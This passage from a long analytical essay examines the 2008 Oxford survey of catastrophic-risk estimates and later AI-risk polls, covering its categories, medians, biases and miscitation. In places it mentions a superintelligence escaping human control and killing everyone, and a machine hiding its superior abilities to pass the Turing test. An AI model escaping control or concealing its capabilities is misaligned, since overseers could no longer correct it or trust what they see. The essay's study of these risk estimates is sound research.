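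This defends the ranking better than it defends the 19%. Asteroid specialists may well be gloomier about the human future than their colleagues, even if they have no interest in AI. But general gloom would tend to raise the estimate for every risk, and could leave the order unchanged. To push AI up the list, the conference would have had to attract people who worried about AI in particular, and it may have done so. Bailey noted in Reason's *TEOTWAWKI!* that Bostrom's institute concentrated on how radical technologies such as AI, nanotechnology and life extension would affect humanity. Delegates who admired that work had an extra reason to register. The variety of the lecturers is weak evidence about the delegates, and nobody knows how many of the completed forms came from each group.

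Testing whether selection explains the estimates would require answers from equally knowledgeable people who did not attend the conference. Members of the Society for Risk Analysis, whose president, Jonathan Wiener, was one of the lecturers, would have made a reasonable comparison group. Lower estimates from them would suggest that the conference had drawn pessimists, but would undermine the ranking only if the gap between the two groups were wider for AI than for war or disease.

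Anyone who attributes the high estimates to knowledge would need to show that learning about AI raises people's estimates. The organisers could have tested this by handing out the same form on Thursday evening and again on Sunday. A rise might still have come from Yudkowsky's skill as a speaker, since nobody gave a second lecture on AI to argue the other side. A breakdown of the answers by profession would have helped more, but Sandberg and Bostrom published none. If the astronomers and arms-control specialists had ranked AI as high as the futurists did, it would be hard to explain the result by a prior interest in AI.

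## What counted as a separate risk

Participants could rank only the risks on the form, and a ranking can change if the risks are divided differently. In the book launched at the conference, Bostrom and Cirkovic complained that a 2007 World Economic Forum survey had defined several risks so poorly that its results were hard to interpret. For example, chronic disease in rich countries would occur when obesity, diabetes and heart disease "become widespread", which by most standards they already were. Bostrom and Cirkovic concluded that risks must be clearly defined before anyone ranks them. The report by Sandberg and Bostrom gives only the labels of the eight rows, without definitions.

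### What each row covered

The labels classify disasters by different criteria. War is a kind of event, a nanotechnology weapon is a means of killing, and nuclear terrorism combines a weapon with a type of attacker. Superintelligent AI could be either the attacker or the means. One disaster can therefore fit several rows, and nothing in the report suggests that participants had to choose between them.

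"All wars" is the broadest category. It must include nuclear wars and could include wars fought with nanotechnology weapons. The median for extinction was 4% for all wars and 5% for nanotechnology weapons. If every participant had counted any use of these weapons as war and answered consistently, the median for all wars would have been at least 5%. Unless blank answers explain the gap, some participants overlooked the overlap or had something other than war in mind, such as a lone attacker releasing replicators.

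The nuclear war row combines deliberate and accidental wars. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate. If he had, the deaths would have belonged in this row, although neither side wanted a war. The label is also ambiguous because it refers to people killed "in" nuclear wars. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, Sandberg wrote that the deaths in recent simulations of nuclear winter came from famine, not the bombs. Someone who read "in" strictly might have excluded famine, which is the most likely way for a nuclear war to kill everyone.

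Nuclear terrorism overlaps with nuclear war as well. Potter and Ackerman's chapter in the 2008 book covers the possibility that terrorists trick a nuclear state into launching a strike. The median estimate for extinction from nuclear terrorism was only 0.03%, so most participants must have considered this scenario very unlikely, forgotten it or counted it as war.

An engineered pandemic could start with an attack or a mistake. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom described a terrorist's doomsday virus and a real case in which Australian researchers accidentally produced a lethal mouse virus while trying to make a contraceptive one. The boundary between engineered and natural pandemics isn't sharp either. Scientists had rebuilt the extinct 1918 influenza virus by 2008, and if it had escaped from a laboratory, participants could have argued for counting the outbreak as engineered or natural.

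Nanotechnology is the only one of these hazards with separate rows for weapons and accidents. The survey may have taken this division from Bostrom's 2002 paper, but he warned that the distinction can blur. Armed forces might keep dangerous systems on alert, making accidents hard to avoid, and a state might make its own systems risky on purpose so that rivals took its threats seriously. The standard example of an accident is "gray goo", but GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* points out that somebody would have to design the replicators deliberately. Phoenix, who had lectured on nanotechnology in 2008, told Open Philanthropy (2014) that he did not consider gray goo the main threat, partly because making it would serve no practical purpose. A likelier accident might be the unintended release of a weapon, which Phoenix and Treder also warned about in their chapter. Such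 an accident would fit both rows.

The survey put every kind of AI failure in one row, whether the cause was a builder's mistake, deliberate misuse by a government or a terrorist, or a machine escaping human control. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* later found these possibilities much more diverse than public debate suggested. The debate tended to concentrate on two extremes, unemployment and a superintelligence fixated on some random goal. The survey's row covered only "superintelligent" AI, so it excluded disasters caused by simpler systems. If a crude program misread a radar signal and launched missiles, the deaths would count as nuclear war.

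The difference between a total and a "single biggest" event matters less for extinction than for a million deaths, but it still matters. If two wars ten years apart together killed everyone, a total would include both. If two engineered pandemics did the same, but neither could have done it alone, a participant who took the "single biggest" label literally would have left them out. Few participants were probably thinking about such sequences.

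### Risks without a row

In *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2009) counts thirteen risks in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, one per chapter. Six of them match rows in the survey. The other seven are volcanic super-eruptions, asteroid and comet impacts, radiation from space, climate change, physics experiments, social collapse and totalitarian government. War in general had a row but no chapter, and the editors admitted that large-scale conventional war deserved one.

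Leaving out asteroids probably made no difference to the top of the ranking. Impacts by kilometre-wide objects are very rare, and most such objects would be too small to cause extinction. William Napier's chapter suggests that an object would need to be about ten kilometres across to have a good chance of causing it. Super-eruptions are more frequent. Geologists have identified enough of them to suggest at least one every 50,000 years, or a chance of about 0.2% per century. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia, about 75,000 years ago, may have reduced humanity to roughly 4,000 people. But even if super-eruptions happened at that rate and every one caused human extinction, the risk would be far below the 5% estimated for AI.

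Climate change is harder to place. In *Lecture Abstracts*, Frame wrote that speculation about climate change as an existential risk lay well outside established scientific knowledge, and Sandberg thought climate change would mainly make other risks worse. A participant who expected droughts to start wars could have counted the resulting deaths under "all wars", but there was no obvious row for deaths from a famine without a war.

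A row for totalitarian government would probably have mattered most at the lowest threshold, a million deaths. Bostrom and Cirkovic blame totalitarian rule in Germany, the Soviet Union and China for tens of millions of deaths in the twentieth century, and participants could easily have given a repetition a higher probability than the 10% they gave to a million deaths from AI. The row might have ranked low for extinction, since a totalitarian government needs people to rule.

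The survey had no row for unforeseen disasters, although Sandberg listed "other bangs" among the conference's four top existential concerns. Participants could write in such risks, but the overall estimate of extinction was the only probability that could include them.

### Three hard cases

If a superintelligent AI designed a virus and used it to kill everyone, a survey participant could fairly count this under superintelligent AI, engineered pandemics or both. The choice can reverse the order of the two risks without any change in the participant's beliefs. For example, a participant might see a 5% chance that AI will end humanity, with a virus as the weapon in half of those cases, and a separate 1% chance that people will make a virus that ends humanity. Sorting by who is responsible gives 5% for AI and 1% for engineered pandemics. Sorting by cause of death gives 2.5% for AI and 3.5% for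 pandemics. Counting the AI's virus under both gives 5% and 3.5%.

If a state used AI to design nanotechnology weapons and then attacked its rivals, the deaths would clearly belong under both nanotechnology weapons and all wars. They would belong under AI only if the system was superintelligent, and even then a participant might reasonably attribute them to the state. If the weapons escaped from a factory before any attack, nanotechnology accidents would be a fair choice too. The lecturers had a similar case in mind, since Treder and Phoenix listed "radically enhanced intelligences" among the dangers of molecular manufacturing in *Small Machines, Big Choices*. Bostrom had described the reverse in 2002, when he wrote that a human mind copied into a computer and made vastly more intelligent might perfect nanotechnology by itself.

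A nuclear war that began because two countries were racing to build AI would count under nuclear wars and all wars. It would not count in the AI row, because no superintelligence would have killed anyone, and one might not even exist yet. Some people see AI as a contributor to other catastrophes. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, by Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, later described AI's military uses this way. A participant who held this view in 2008 might have been very worried about AI and still given the AI row a low figure.

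### Merging and splitting the rows

The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% for nanotechnology weapons and 0.5% for nanotechnology accidents. Adding the two gives about 5.5%, which would put nanotechnology alone in first place, ahead of AI. Medians don't add exactly, but each person's estimate for all nanotechnology should be at least as high as their estimate for its weapons, so the merged median would be at least 5% if the same people answered both questions.

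Splitting AI has a similar effect. If 3 of its 5 percentage points came from accidents and 2 from misuse, AI accidents would rank third, behind nanotechnology weapons and all wars, and AI misuse would tie with engineered pandemics. The table shows this and other possible divisions, using invented figures for the split rows.

| Division of the risks | First | Next |
|---|---|---|
| As in the survey | Nanotechnology weapons and AI, 5% each | All wars, 4% |
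| Nanotechnology weapons and accidents merged | Nanotechnology, about 5.5% | AI, 5% |
| AI split into accidents (3%) and misuse (2%) | Nanotechnology weapons, 5% | All wars, 4% |
| Nanotechnology weapons split into use by states (3%) and by others (2%) | AI, 5% | All wars, 4% |
| Nanotechnology weapons merged with all wars | War and nanotechnology weapons, 5% to 9% | AI, 5% |

The range in the last row depends on how far the participants had already counted nanotechnology weapons as war. The merged risk could be as low as 5%, tying with AI, if the two categories overlapped completely, and would be about 9% if they didn't overlap at all.

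Real participants might not have simply divided up their 5%, since people tend to give a higher total when a question lists the parts of an event separately. Someone who gave 5% to AI in general might have given 5% to accidents and another 2% to misuse, and AI accidents would then still have tied for first place.

Some differences are too large for any reasonable regrouping to remove. If AI's 5% were split into ten equal risks of 0.5%, each would still be ten times the 0.05% for a natural pandemic. Merging natural and engineered pandemics gives only about 2%, which is still below the figure for AI. The survey therefore supports the claim that participants thought AI was much more likely than natural disease to end humanity, but not that they thought it more likely than every other cause.

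### Accident or misuse

Because AI had only one row, the medians don't show which kind of failure the participants feared. Someone who feared a programming mistake and someone who feared that a terrorist would seize control of a superintelligence could both have written 5%. These fears call for different precautions, since better engineering might prevent the mistake but would do little to stop the terrorist.

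The lectures partly show what the participants had heard. Yudkowsky's abstract describes intelligence as a positive and negative force that people may overlook because it is hard to analyse, but doesn't explain how AI might kill anyone. The programme of the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference (2008) lists his lecture under "Unintended Consequences", which suggests an accident. It lists Treder and Phoenix's lecture there too, though the first danger in their abstract is an arms race leading to global war, and the book puts their chapter under "Risks from hostile acts". The book also puts biotechnology under hostile acts, but the conference put it under "Nature". Bostrom and Cirkovic called their choice of category "often fairly arbitrary", so these headings are weak evidence, although they classed AI as an unintended consequence in both the book and the conference programme.

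Bailey's report in Reason is more helpful. Yudkowsky showed a diagram of all possible minds in which human minds were a small dot, and argued that two AIs could differ from each other far more than people differ from chimpanzees. He also argued that picking a friendly mind from this range was a hard, unsolved problem, and that an unfriendly one would kill everybody. In this account, the builders make a mistake and then cannot control the result, so accident and loss of control are two stages of the same disaster, and giving them separate rows would make little sense. Misuse could have had its own row, but Bailey doesn't report Yudkowsky discussing it.

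Bostrom had considered misuse in 2002, when he wrote that a small group in control of the first superintelligence could choose its goals and use it to set up a world government. But he classed this as a repressive regime that might waste most of humanity's potential, not as a cause of sudden extinction. His example of AI causing extinction was a "badly programmed superintelligence" whose makers gave it the wrong goals by mistake. A participant who accepted Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's account would have attributed most of the extinction risk from AI to accidents.

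Participants may not all have accepted these distinctions. Some recommended crash programmes in AI, nanotechnology and cognitive enhancement, partly so that these technologies would be in the right hands, which suggests that they worried about who would control them. But Sandberg and Bostrom summarise the advice on all three technologies together, so the worry may have been mainly about nanotechnology.

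## How guesses became medians, and what critics say

The participants would have given different answers even if they had all understood the eight rows in the same way. To get one figure for each box in the table, Sandberg and Bostrom left out the blanks and took the median of the remaining guesses.

### Blank answers

A blank answer can mean "I don't know" or "this will never happen". Sandberg and Bostrom noted that some of the blanks they omitted might have meant a probability of zero, but they did not say how many answers were blank.

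To see how much this could matter, suppose thirteen people receive the form. Nine put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and four leave the box empty.

| Treatment of the four blanks (invented figures) | Answers counted | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop all four | 9 | 5% | 10.7% |
| Count two as zero and drop two | 11 | 3% | 8.7% |
| Count all four as zero | 13 | 2% | 7.4% |

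A fall of this size in the real survey would have put AI below all wars, which had a median of 4%. Participants who thought nobody would ever build a superintelligence or a nanofactory had an obvious reason to leave those rows blank. But some people who believed that any war would leave survivors may also have left the row for wars blank instead of entering zero.

The pattern of blanks on each form would have helped to interpret them. Someone who wrote 98% and 30% for war and then left the extinction box empty probably meant zero or close to it, but an empty AI row could mean either zero or no opinion. A "no opinion" box would have removed most of the doubt.

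### What the median leaves out

One person can hardly distort a median. In the invented example, the most worried participant could have written 99% instead of 50%, and the median would still have been 5%. A reader who sees only the median therefore cannot tell how worried that person was.

The median and mean can differ widely on questions like these. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle half spanned 19 percentage points. Aird records a similar gap on the forecasting site Metaculus, where in July 2019 the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 1% and the mean was 8%.

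It is not obvious whether readers should prefer the median or the mean. If nine people say an event is impossible and a tenth gives it a 50% chance, the median is zero. But someone who thought all ten were equally likely to be right would put the chance at 5%, which is the mean. Beard and colleagues cite studies suggesting that giving extra weight to outlying opinions works better than simple averaging. However, a few careless or theatrical answers can change the mean a lot. Sandberg and Bostrom printed no means, so anyone who wants them for 2008 has to work them out from the dots on the charts.

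### Biases and round numbers

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that two cognitive biases, unpacking bias and the availability heuristic, had probably affected the results, along with "old-fashioned optimism and pessimism".

Unpacking bias is the tendency to give an event a higher total probability when a question splits it into named parts. People may give a low figure when asked how likely a car is to break down this year. If they are asked about the battery, tyres, brakes and engine separately, they will probably think of more ways for the car to fail, and their separate figures will tend to add up to more than the first figure. The 2008 form named eight ways for people to die, so participants may have given a higher overall risk of extinction than they would have without the list. The organisers could have tested for this by asking half the participants only the overall question.

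The effect of availability bias is harder to determine. It could have raised the estimate for AI, because killer machines are common in films and novels, or the estimate for nuclear war, which many participants would have grown up fearing. Sandberg and Bostrom did not try to correct for either bias, and it is hard to see how they could have done so afterwards.

Training respondents beforehand might have helped a little. Beard and colleagues report that a few hours with free tools can teach most people to judge reliably how uncertain they are, and that a single hour of training in probability noticeably improved forecasts of world events. Such training helps people express what they know, but it can't supply missing evidence about superintelligence.

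People also tend to guess in familiar numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, so the median can stay at one of these numbers even when opinions shift. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked one group a question and asked a different group the same question with the words "within the next 100 years" added. The mean was 16.2% without those words and 14.4% with them, but the median was exactly 5% in both groups.

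With an even number of answers, the median is halfway between the middle two, so it may be a number that nobody at the conference wrote. The 4% for extinction by all wars could have come from one person who wrote 3% and another who wrote 5%, and the 0.03% for nuclear terrorism could have come from 0.01% and 0.05%.

The gap between 5% for AI and 4% for war could easily be chance as well. Suppose twenty people gave these invented answers for AI, in percentages:

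0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 20, 25, 30, 50, 80

The median is 5%. If the twenty were a random sample from some larger group, a standard 95% confidence interval for that group's median would run from the sixth answer to the fifteenth, or from 1% to 10%. A one-percentage-point difference is tiny by comparison. The participants in 2008 were not a random sample of any group, which adds error that no such interval covers.

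The gap could still be meaningful if nearly all the respondents, who answered both questions, put AI slightly above war. The order would then reliably reflect the group's views, even though the two figures were close. The medians alone don't show how many respondents put AI higher.

The answer format can also affect the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, with a question adapted from Grace and colleagues. The audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and before the event the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. The paper lists the ranges as one possible reason for the difference, along with a self-selected audience, a change in the wording, and more than two years of progress in AI. The comparison cannot separate these causes, though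 it would be surprising if the ranges explained most of a tenfold gap.

### The 19% and its parts

The eight medians for extinction add up to 17.58%, slightly less than the 19% that participants gave for extinction from all causes. Simple addition overstates the total a little, because it counts twice any future in which two of the disasters would each have been enough to kill everyone. If the eight causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them ends humanity is one minus the chance of escaping them all:

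1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 16.4%

Leaving out nuclear wars, which the row for all wars already includes, lowers this to about 15.6%.

Medians from a group don't add up the way one person's estimates do, so dangers that had no row, such as asteroids, climate change and disasters nobody had thought of, don't necessarily explain the difference between 16.4% and 19%. Those dangers would need a combined chance of about 3% to make up the difference, which sounds reasonable, but that calculation treats the medians as if they came from one person. An example with three imaginary respondents, who recognise only three risks and add them up to get a total, shows the problem.

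| Imaginary respondent | AI | Nanotechnology | War | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| Ben | 1% | 10% | 1% | 12% |
| Carla | 1% | 1% | 10% | 12% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% | 12% |

All three agree that the total risk is 12%, but the medians for the separate risks add up to only 3%. The sum of the medians can also be too high. If each of them gave zero to a different risk and 5% to the other two, the medians would add up to 15%, although everyone's total was 10%.

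The small difference between 17.58% and 19% is therefore poor evidence that the participants were consistent. A large difference would not have proved them inconsistent either, since specialists who each feared one hazard most would answer like Ann, Ben and Carla. Means don't have this problem as long as everyone answers every question. In the table, the mean for each risk is 4%, and the three add up to 12%.

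### The debate over methods

Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel compared ways of estimating extinction risk in a 2013 article in the journal Risk Analysis. They used the term "holistic probability assessment" for an expert's direct guess, reached by informed reflection. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) reports that Tonn and Stiefel judged each method by nine criteria, including the effort it required, its transparency, its credibility with policymakers and its accuracy in other fields. They found strengths and weaknesses in every method and did not rank the methods overall. A direct guess takes little effort, but it isn't transparent, because nobody can inspect the reasoning behind a bare figure such as 5%.

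Some of the alternatives still rely on opinion but require people to explain their reasoning. In evidential reasoning, an expert states how far each piece of evidence supports survival or extinction, and may leave some of the probability unassigned. In an example that Beard and colleagues repeat, human adaptability might support a 30% chance of surviving the next thousand years and a 10% chance of not surviving. The other 60% represents what the expert doesn't know, which respondents could not record on the 2008 form. Another method is to imagine as many routes to extinction as possible and then estimate what share of all possible futures they represent.

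Tonn and Stiefel proposed keeping the direct guess, but asking a panel of experts for an overall figure only after showing them the results of all the other methods. Rowe and Beard objected that this might confuse results that suit different purposes. Past frequencies are very useful for natural hazards, for example, but can be worse than useless for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

Rowe and Beard expanded this work with James Fox into the 2020 review that graded averaged opinion surveys medium for rigour and low for handling uncertainty. The grade for rigour was medium because surveys can combine several perspectives, but many organisers take little care over whom they ask. The grade for uncertainty was low because respondents rarely state how confident they are. Beard and colleagues also graded surveys low for usefulness, which covered credibility with scientists and insight into how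 to manage a risk. Two years earlier, Rowe and Beard had rated survey results highly for being easy to communicate and use. These two ratings are compatible because a figure like 5% is easy to repeat but doesn't show how to reduce the risk.

A fault tree is more informative. It works backwards from a disaster through the events that would have to happen first. Rowe and Beard describe one by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, in which a catastrophe from superintelligent AI requires six conditions to all hold. If each condition had a 60% chance given the ones before it (an invented figure), the result would be about 4.7%, close to the survey's 5%. The probabilities would still be guesses, but a critic could dispute any of the six, and a government could look for the one that was cheapest to prevent.

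In their review, Beard, Rowe and Fox most sharply criticize existential risk researchers for still frequently citing the results of badly applied methods when sounder ones exist. They think this leads to worse decisions and gives researchers little reason to improve.

In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie cited the survey's median estimate of 2% for an engineered pandemic, while acknowledging the survey's weaknesses. They also built a simple model of pandemics arising from laboratory research, whether by accident or misuse. Rowe and Beard give the model's result as an annual risk of existential catastrophe between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million. Even the higher figure amounts to less than 0.01% by 2100, which is less than 1/200 of the survey's median. But the model covers only one source of engineered pandemics, and it assumes that one in ten thousand such pandemics would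 threaten humanity's existence, a figure the two described as a conservative guess. The model's main advantage over the survey is that readers can see this assumption and substitute their own.

The complaint is weaker for AI because every estimate of AI risk in the review relied on opinion. Anyone who wanted a figure could only choose how carefully to collect opinions.

*Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply by Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, multiplies the chance of an initial event by the chance that its harm would then pass the threshold for existential catastrophe, much like the earlier formula for AI. For nuclear war, the first chance depends on crises, false alarms and leaders, and the second on smoke, harvests and how well the survivors cope. Few people know both subjects, but the 2008 form required each participant to combine them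 in one number.

Baum also found that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be, so better analysis usually takes more work. He added that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability. A government could reasonably secure its stocks of enriched uranium without knowing whether the chance of extinction by nuclear terrorism was 0.03% or 0.3%.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted a trade-off between rigour and ease, but argued that researchers could easily do better on both. The 2008 survey supports their argument. Asking participants for a sentence of explanation, or for a range as well as a best guess, would have taken almost no effort. A Delphi panel would have taken far more, and it is hard to blame the organisers of a four-day conference for not running one.

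### How the figures spread

Writers who cited Sandberg and Bostrom's survey often left out the report's caveats, which take up only a few lines. In Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained*, for example, Phil Torres and Peter Boghossian wrote that "a 2008 survey of experts" had put the probability of extinction this century at 19%. They omitted the word "informal" and the warning about biases, though they did say such estimates could be wrong.

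The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, or about 9.5% over a century. From this, Torres and Boghossian calculated that a person was at least 9.5 times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. They used the 19%, a guess from a conference, to suggest that Stern's figure was, if anything, low. But Stern's team had assumed the risk to justify valuing future welfare slightly less than present welfare, since there might be no future people, and was not trying to estimate how likely extinction was.

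The total later became a range. In 2018, someone asked for better estimates in *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. The questioner had been telling people that the risk of extinction by 2100 was "~10% or 5-19%", based on the survey, the Stern Review and a Vox article by Liv Boeree, which cited the survey and gave a "5 to 19 percent chance of complete human extinction". The questioner did not know where the 5% had come from, and nobody who replied explained it. The survey does contain a 5%, but it is the median for AI and for nanotechnology weapons, each taken alone, not a low estimate of the total. The questioner admitted that the best available justification for the 10% was an informal survey from 2008.

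One reader in the same discussion was "thoroughly shocked" by these numbers and concluded that effective altruists should work only on existential risk. Another replied that donors need to know how much a donation would reduce a risk, as well as how large the risk is.

In *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) gave probabilities for twelve dangers. They called these "placeholder estimates" that later work would refine. Rowe and Beard found that the report cited Sandberg and Bostrom's survey among its sources for AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, and as the only source for a category called "unknown consequences". Pamlin and Armstrong gave that category a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation for good or killing everyone within a century, but Sandberg and Bostrom had published no probability for unknown risks.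 The citation also gives the survey's title as "Global catastrophic risks survey civil wars 98.3", which seems to include part of the survey's table by mistake. Perhaps somebody copied it from an automatic index without checking the original.

Other writers were more careful. An old copy of the Wikipedia article *Global catastrophic risk* reproduces the extinction column but calls the survey "informal", includes the advice to take the results with a grain of salt, and notes that the list omitted climate change. But like Vice, it calls the respondents "experts", whereas Sandberg and Bostrom wrote only "participants".

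Beard and colleagues criticized careless citation but made a mistake of their own. Their appendix says the individual risks had no time frame, but two of them had already dated the AI figure "before 2100" in their 2018 working paper. The time frame matters because a 5% risk by 2100 is much more alarming than a 5% risk at some time in the next million years.

In the database of estimates, Aird used the 2100 deadline to convert the 19% into a risk of 0.23% a year, or about 20.5% per century, to compare it with estimates for other periods. The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year, which may be roughly true of asteroids, but the risk from superintelligent AI was virtually zero in 2008 and could only grow.

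The database also gives each estimate of total risk a subjective weight for quality. The 2008 survey has a weight of 10, Metaculus users 3 and individual authors 1, perhaps because the survey pooled more people who had thought about the subject. The unweighted average of the eight estimates that Aird could convert is 18.2% per century, so the survey's 19% looks typical. But Aird warns that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, since many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures. Anyone who read the 19% before estimating may have stayed close to it.

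Beard and colleagues suspect that people respond at least as well to an overconfident result from a small group of "experts" as to a large, well-designed survey with its uncertainty clearly stated. Researchers who admit doubt or explain their reasoning also give critics more to attack.

### The case for rough numbers

Simon Beard wrote in the 2018 discussion that it is sometimes best not to put numbers like these on risks. He had noticed that even when researchers publish a range, commentators tend to pick one figure and forget the rest. He also worried that researchers might count overlapping disasters twice.

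The main argument for giving numbers is that words can hide disagreement. Aird lists Ord's estimate of 10% for existential catastrophe from AI alongside James Fodor's 0.05%, which is two hundred times lower. Both men could have called the danger "unlikely but serious" and appeared to agree. Fodor did not think anyone had enough information to make a sensible estimate, but he gave one anyway to show how far he differed from Ord and which steps in the argument he doubted.

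People who give rough estimates often warn against reading them as precise. Ord said his were meant to convey the right order of magnitude. The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated in 2019 that failures to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. He called this "kind of a random number" and said he would give different answers if asked again. By that standard, only the large gaps in the 2008 table are meaningful.

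Rowe and Beard distinguish three purposes for an estimate. An insurer setting a premium needs an accurate prediction. A government dividing a budget may need only the right order of risks, and researchers who want to start work together may need only a figure they can all provisionally accept. The survey was never accurate enough for an insurer. It could have helped with a budget if the large differences between its estimates were real, and it provided a good enough provisional figure, which is probably why it lasted so long.

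Gregory Lewis, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, made a similar point in the 2018 discussion. He thought the case for reducing existential risk might hold whether the total risk was one in ten or one in a hundred thousand, and that it was more useful to know how much worse AI was than nuclear war. Another participant disagreed, arguing that at the high end of that range, preventing extinction would be a cheap way to save people already alive, so it would appeal even to those who cared little about future generations. At the low end, the money might be better spent on other ways of improving the long-term future. This objection seems stronger than Lewis's argument, because a government cannot tell from a ranking whether even the largest risk on the list is worth much of its budget.

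A wide range would often be more honest than a single figure. Rowe and Beard cite a model by Barrett and colleagues that put the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7%, with 90% confidence. They argue that a possible 7% a year is itself a reason to pay attention, though officials may take such a wide range as a sign that nobody knows anything and ignore it. Cremer and Kemp also complain that the dominant approach to existential risk has failed to learn from risk assessment in other fields.

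The field could borrow a practice from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which attaches a separate level of confidence to its statements of probability. In its reports, "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, while a phrase such as "medium confidence" describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Rowe and Beard suggest doing the same for existential risks, with more confidence in figures for asteroid impacts than in those for AI. The AI row in the 2008 table might then have read "5%, very low confidence", and people copying the number would have been less likely to drop the caveat.

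## Surveys and interviews about AI alone, 2009 to 2014

In 2008 the participants at Oxford estimated only the overall chance that AI would end humanity before 2100, which combined the chance that someone would build a superintelligence with the danger if they did. Researchers who ran polls about AI alone over the next few years mostly asked respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist and say how good or bad the result would be.

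### Conditional and unconditional estimates

A conditional estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI assumes that somebody builds human-level AI. Multiplying it by the chance that somebody does gives the unconditional estimate, which also covers futures without human-level AI.

A person's conditional estimate should be at least as high as their unconditional one if both cover the same disaster and period. Comparing a conditional 18% from 2013 with the unconditional 5% from 2008 therefore doesn't show that fear of AI had more than tripled.

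The conditional wording makes the question easier for sceptics to answer. Someone who thought superintelligence was impossible, and perhaps left the AI row blank in 2008 for that reason, could still say what it would do if it appeared. However, some sceptics reject the conditional question too.

As early as 1973, the British AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. One question concerned the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Because these answers are in words rather than percentages, they can't be compared directly with the 5%.

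### The AGI-09 and AGI-11 surveys

In March 2009 Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a person's broad abilities rather than skill at a single task. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), their paper on the survey, describes 11 of the respondents as academics, six of them PhD students. Most of the others led or did research at companies and independent organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four were actively doing AI research, which could not have been true of the audience at Oxford.

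The questionnaire was also more elaborate than the Oxford form. Baum (2010) writes in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page* that it was modeled mainly on a formal elicitation about how aerosols affect the climate. The three researchers added follow-up questions for each respondent, according to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that collects forecasts about AI.

They asked for the probability of a strongly negative outcome for humanity if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military, or a for-profit company. A machine passes the Turing test if people take it for a human in a written conversation. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that opinions "diverged wildly". Four of the 21 respondents gave more than 60% for every developer. Only four gave the same figure for all three, so the rest thought the danger depended partly on who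 built the AGI first. Several worried more about the AI itself, while others worried more about misuse by the people who controlled it. The 2008 survey had only one row for AI, so it could not show this division between accident and misuse.

The 60% figure is not necessarily more alarming than the 5% from Oxford, because "strongly negative" doesn't specify a number of deaths. A respondent could have counted a dictatorship, or perhaps even mass unemployment, as strongly negative. One respondent predicted that AGI would probably eliminate almost all of today's decently paid jobs.

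Respondents may also have had very different machines in mind. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the academic version of the study, reports that they disagreed strongly about the order in which AI would reach various milestones. One respondent expected AI to do Nobel-quality science before it passed the Turing test, because a machine would have to hide its superior abilities to pass as human. That respondent was judging the danger from a machine already better than most scientists, while another might have been judging one that was just good at conversation. Some respondents asked what the test involved, and the researchers encouraged them to think of an hour's conversation instead of five minutes, since a simple chatbot might pass the shorter version.

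Some participants at Oxford had recommended crash programmes in AI. The specialists at AGI-09 mostly doubted this would work. The researchers asked them to imagine $100 billion a year for AGI research, though a typing error made it $1 billion on some forms. Their predicted dates moved by only a few years, and several thought so much money would slow the field down.

Two years later the documentary maker James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed two multiple-choice questions to people who had attended AGI-11. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that 60 people replied, out of more than 200 registrations, and about 85% thought AGI would be a net positive for humankind. They could answer only "true" or "false", so someone who expected an 80% chance of enormous benefits and a 20% chance of extinction could reasonably have chosen "true". The result is therefore compatible with a great deal of worry.

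### The Winter Intelligence poll

Sandberg and Bostrom handed out another form at the Future of Humanity Institute's first AI conference, in January 2011. This time their report, *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), gave the number of respondents, 35, and a response rate of about 41%. It also included the form, which defined human-level machine intelligence as one that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

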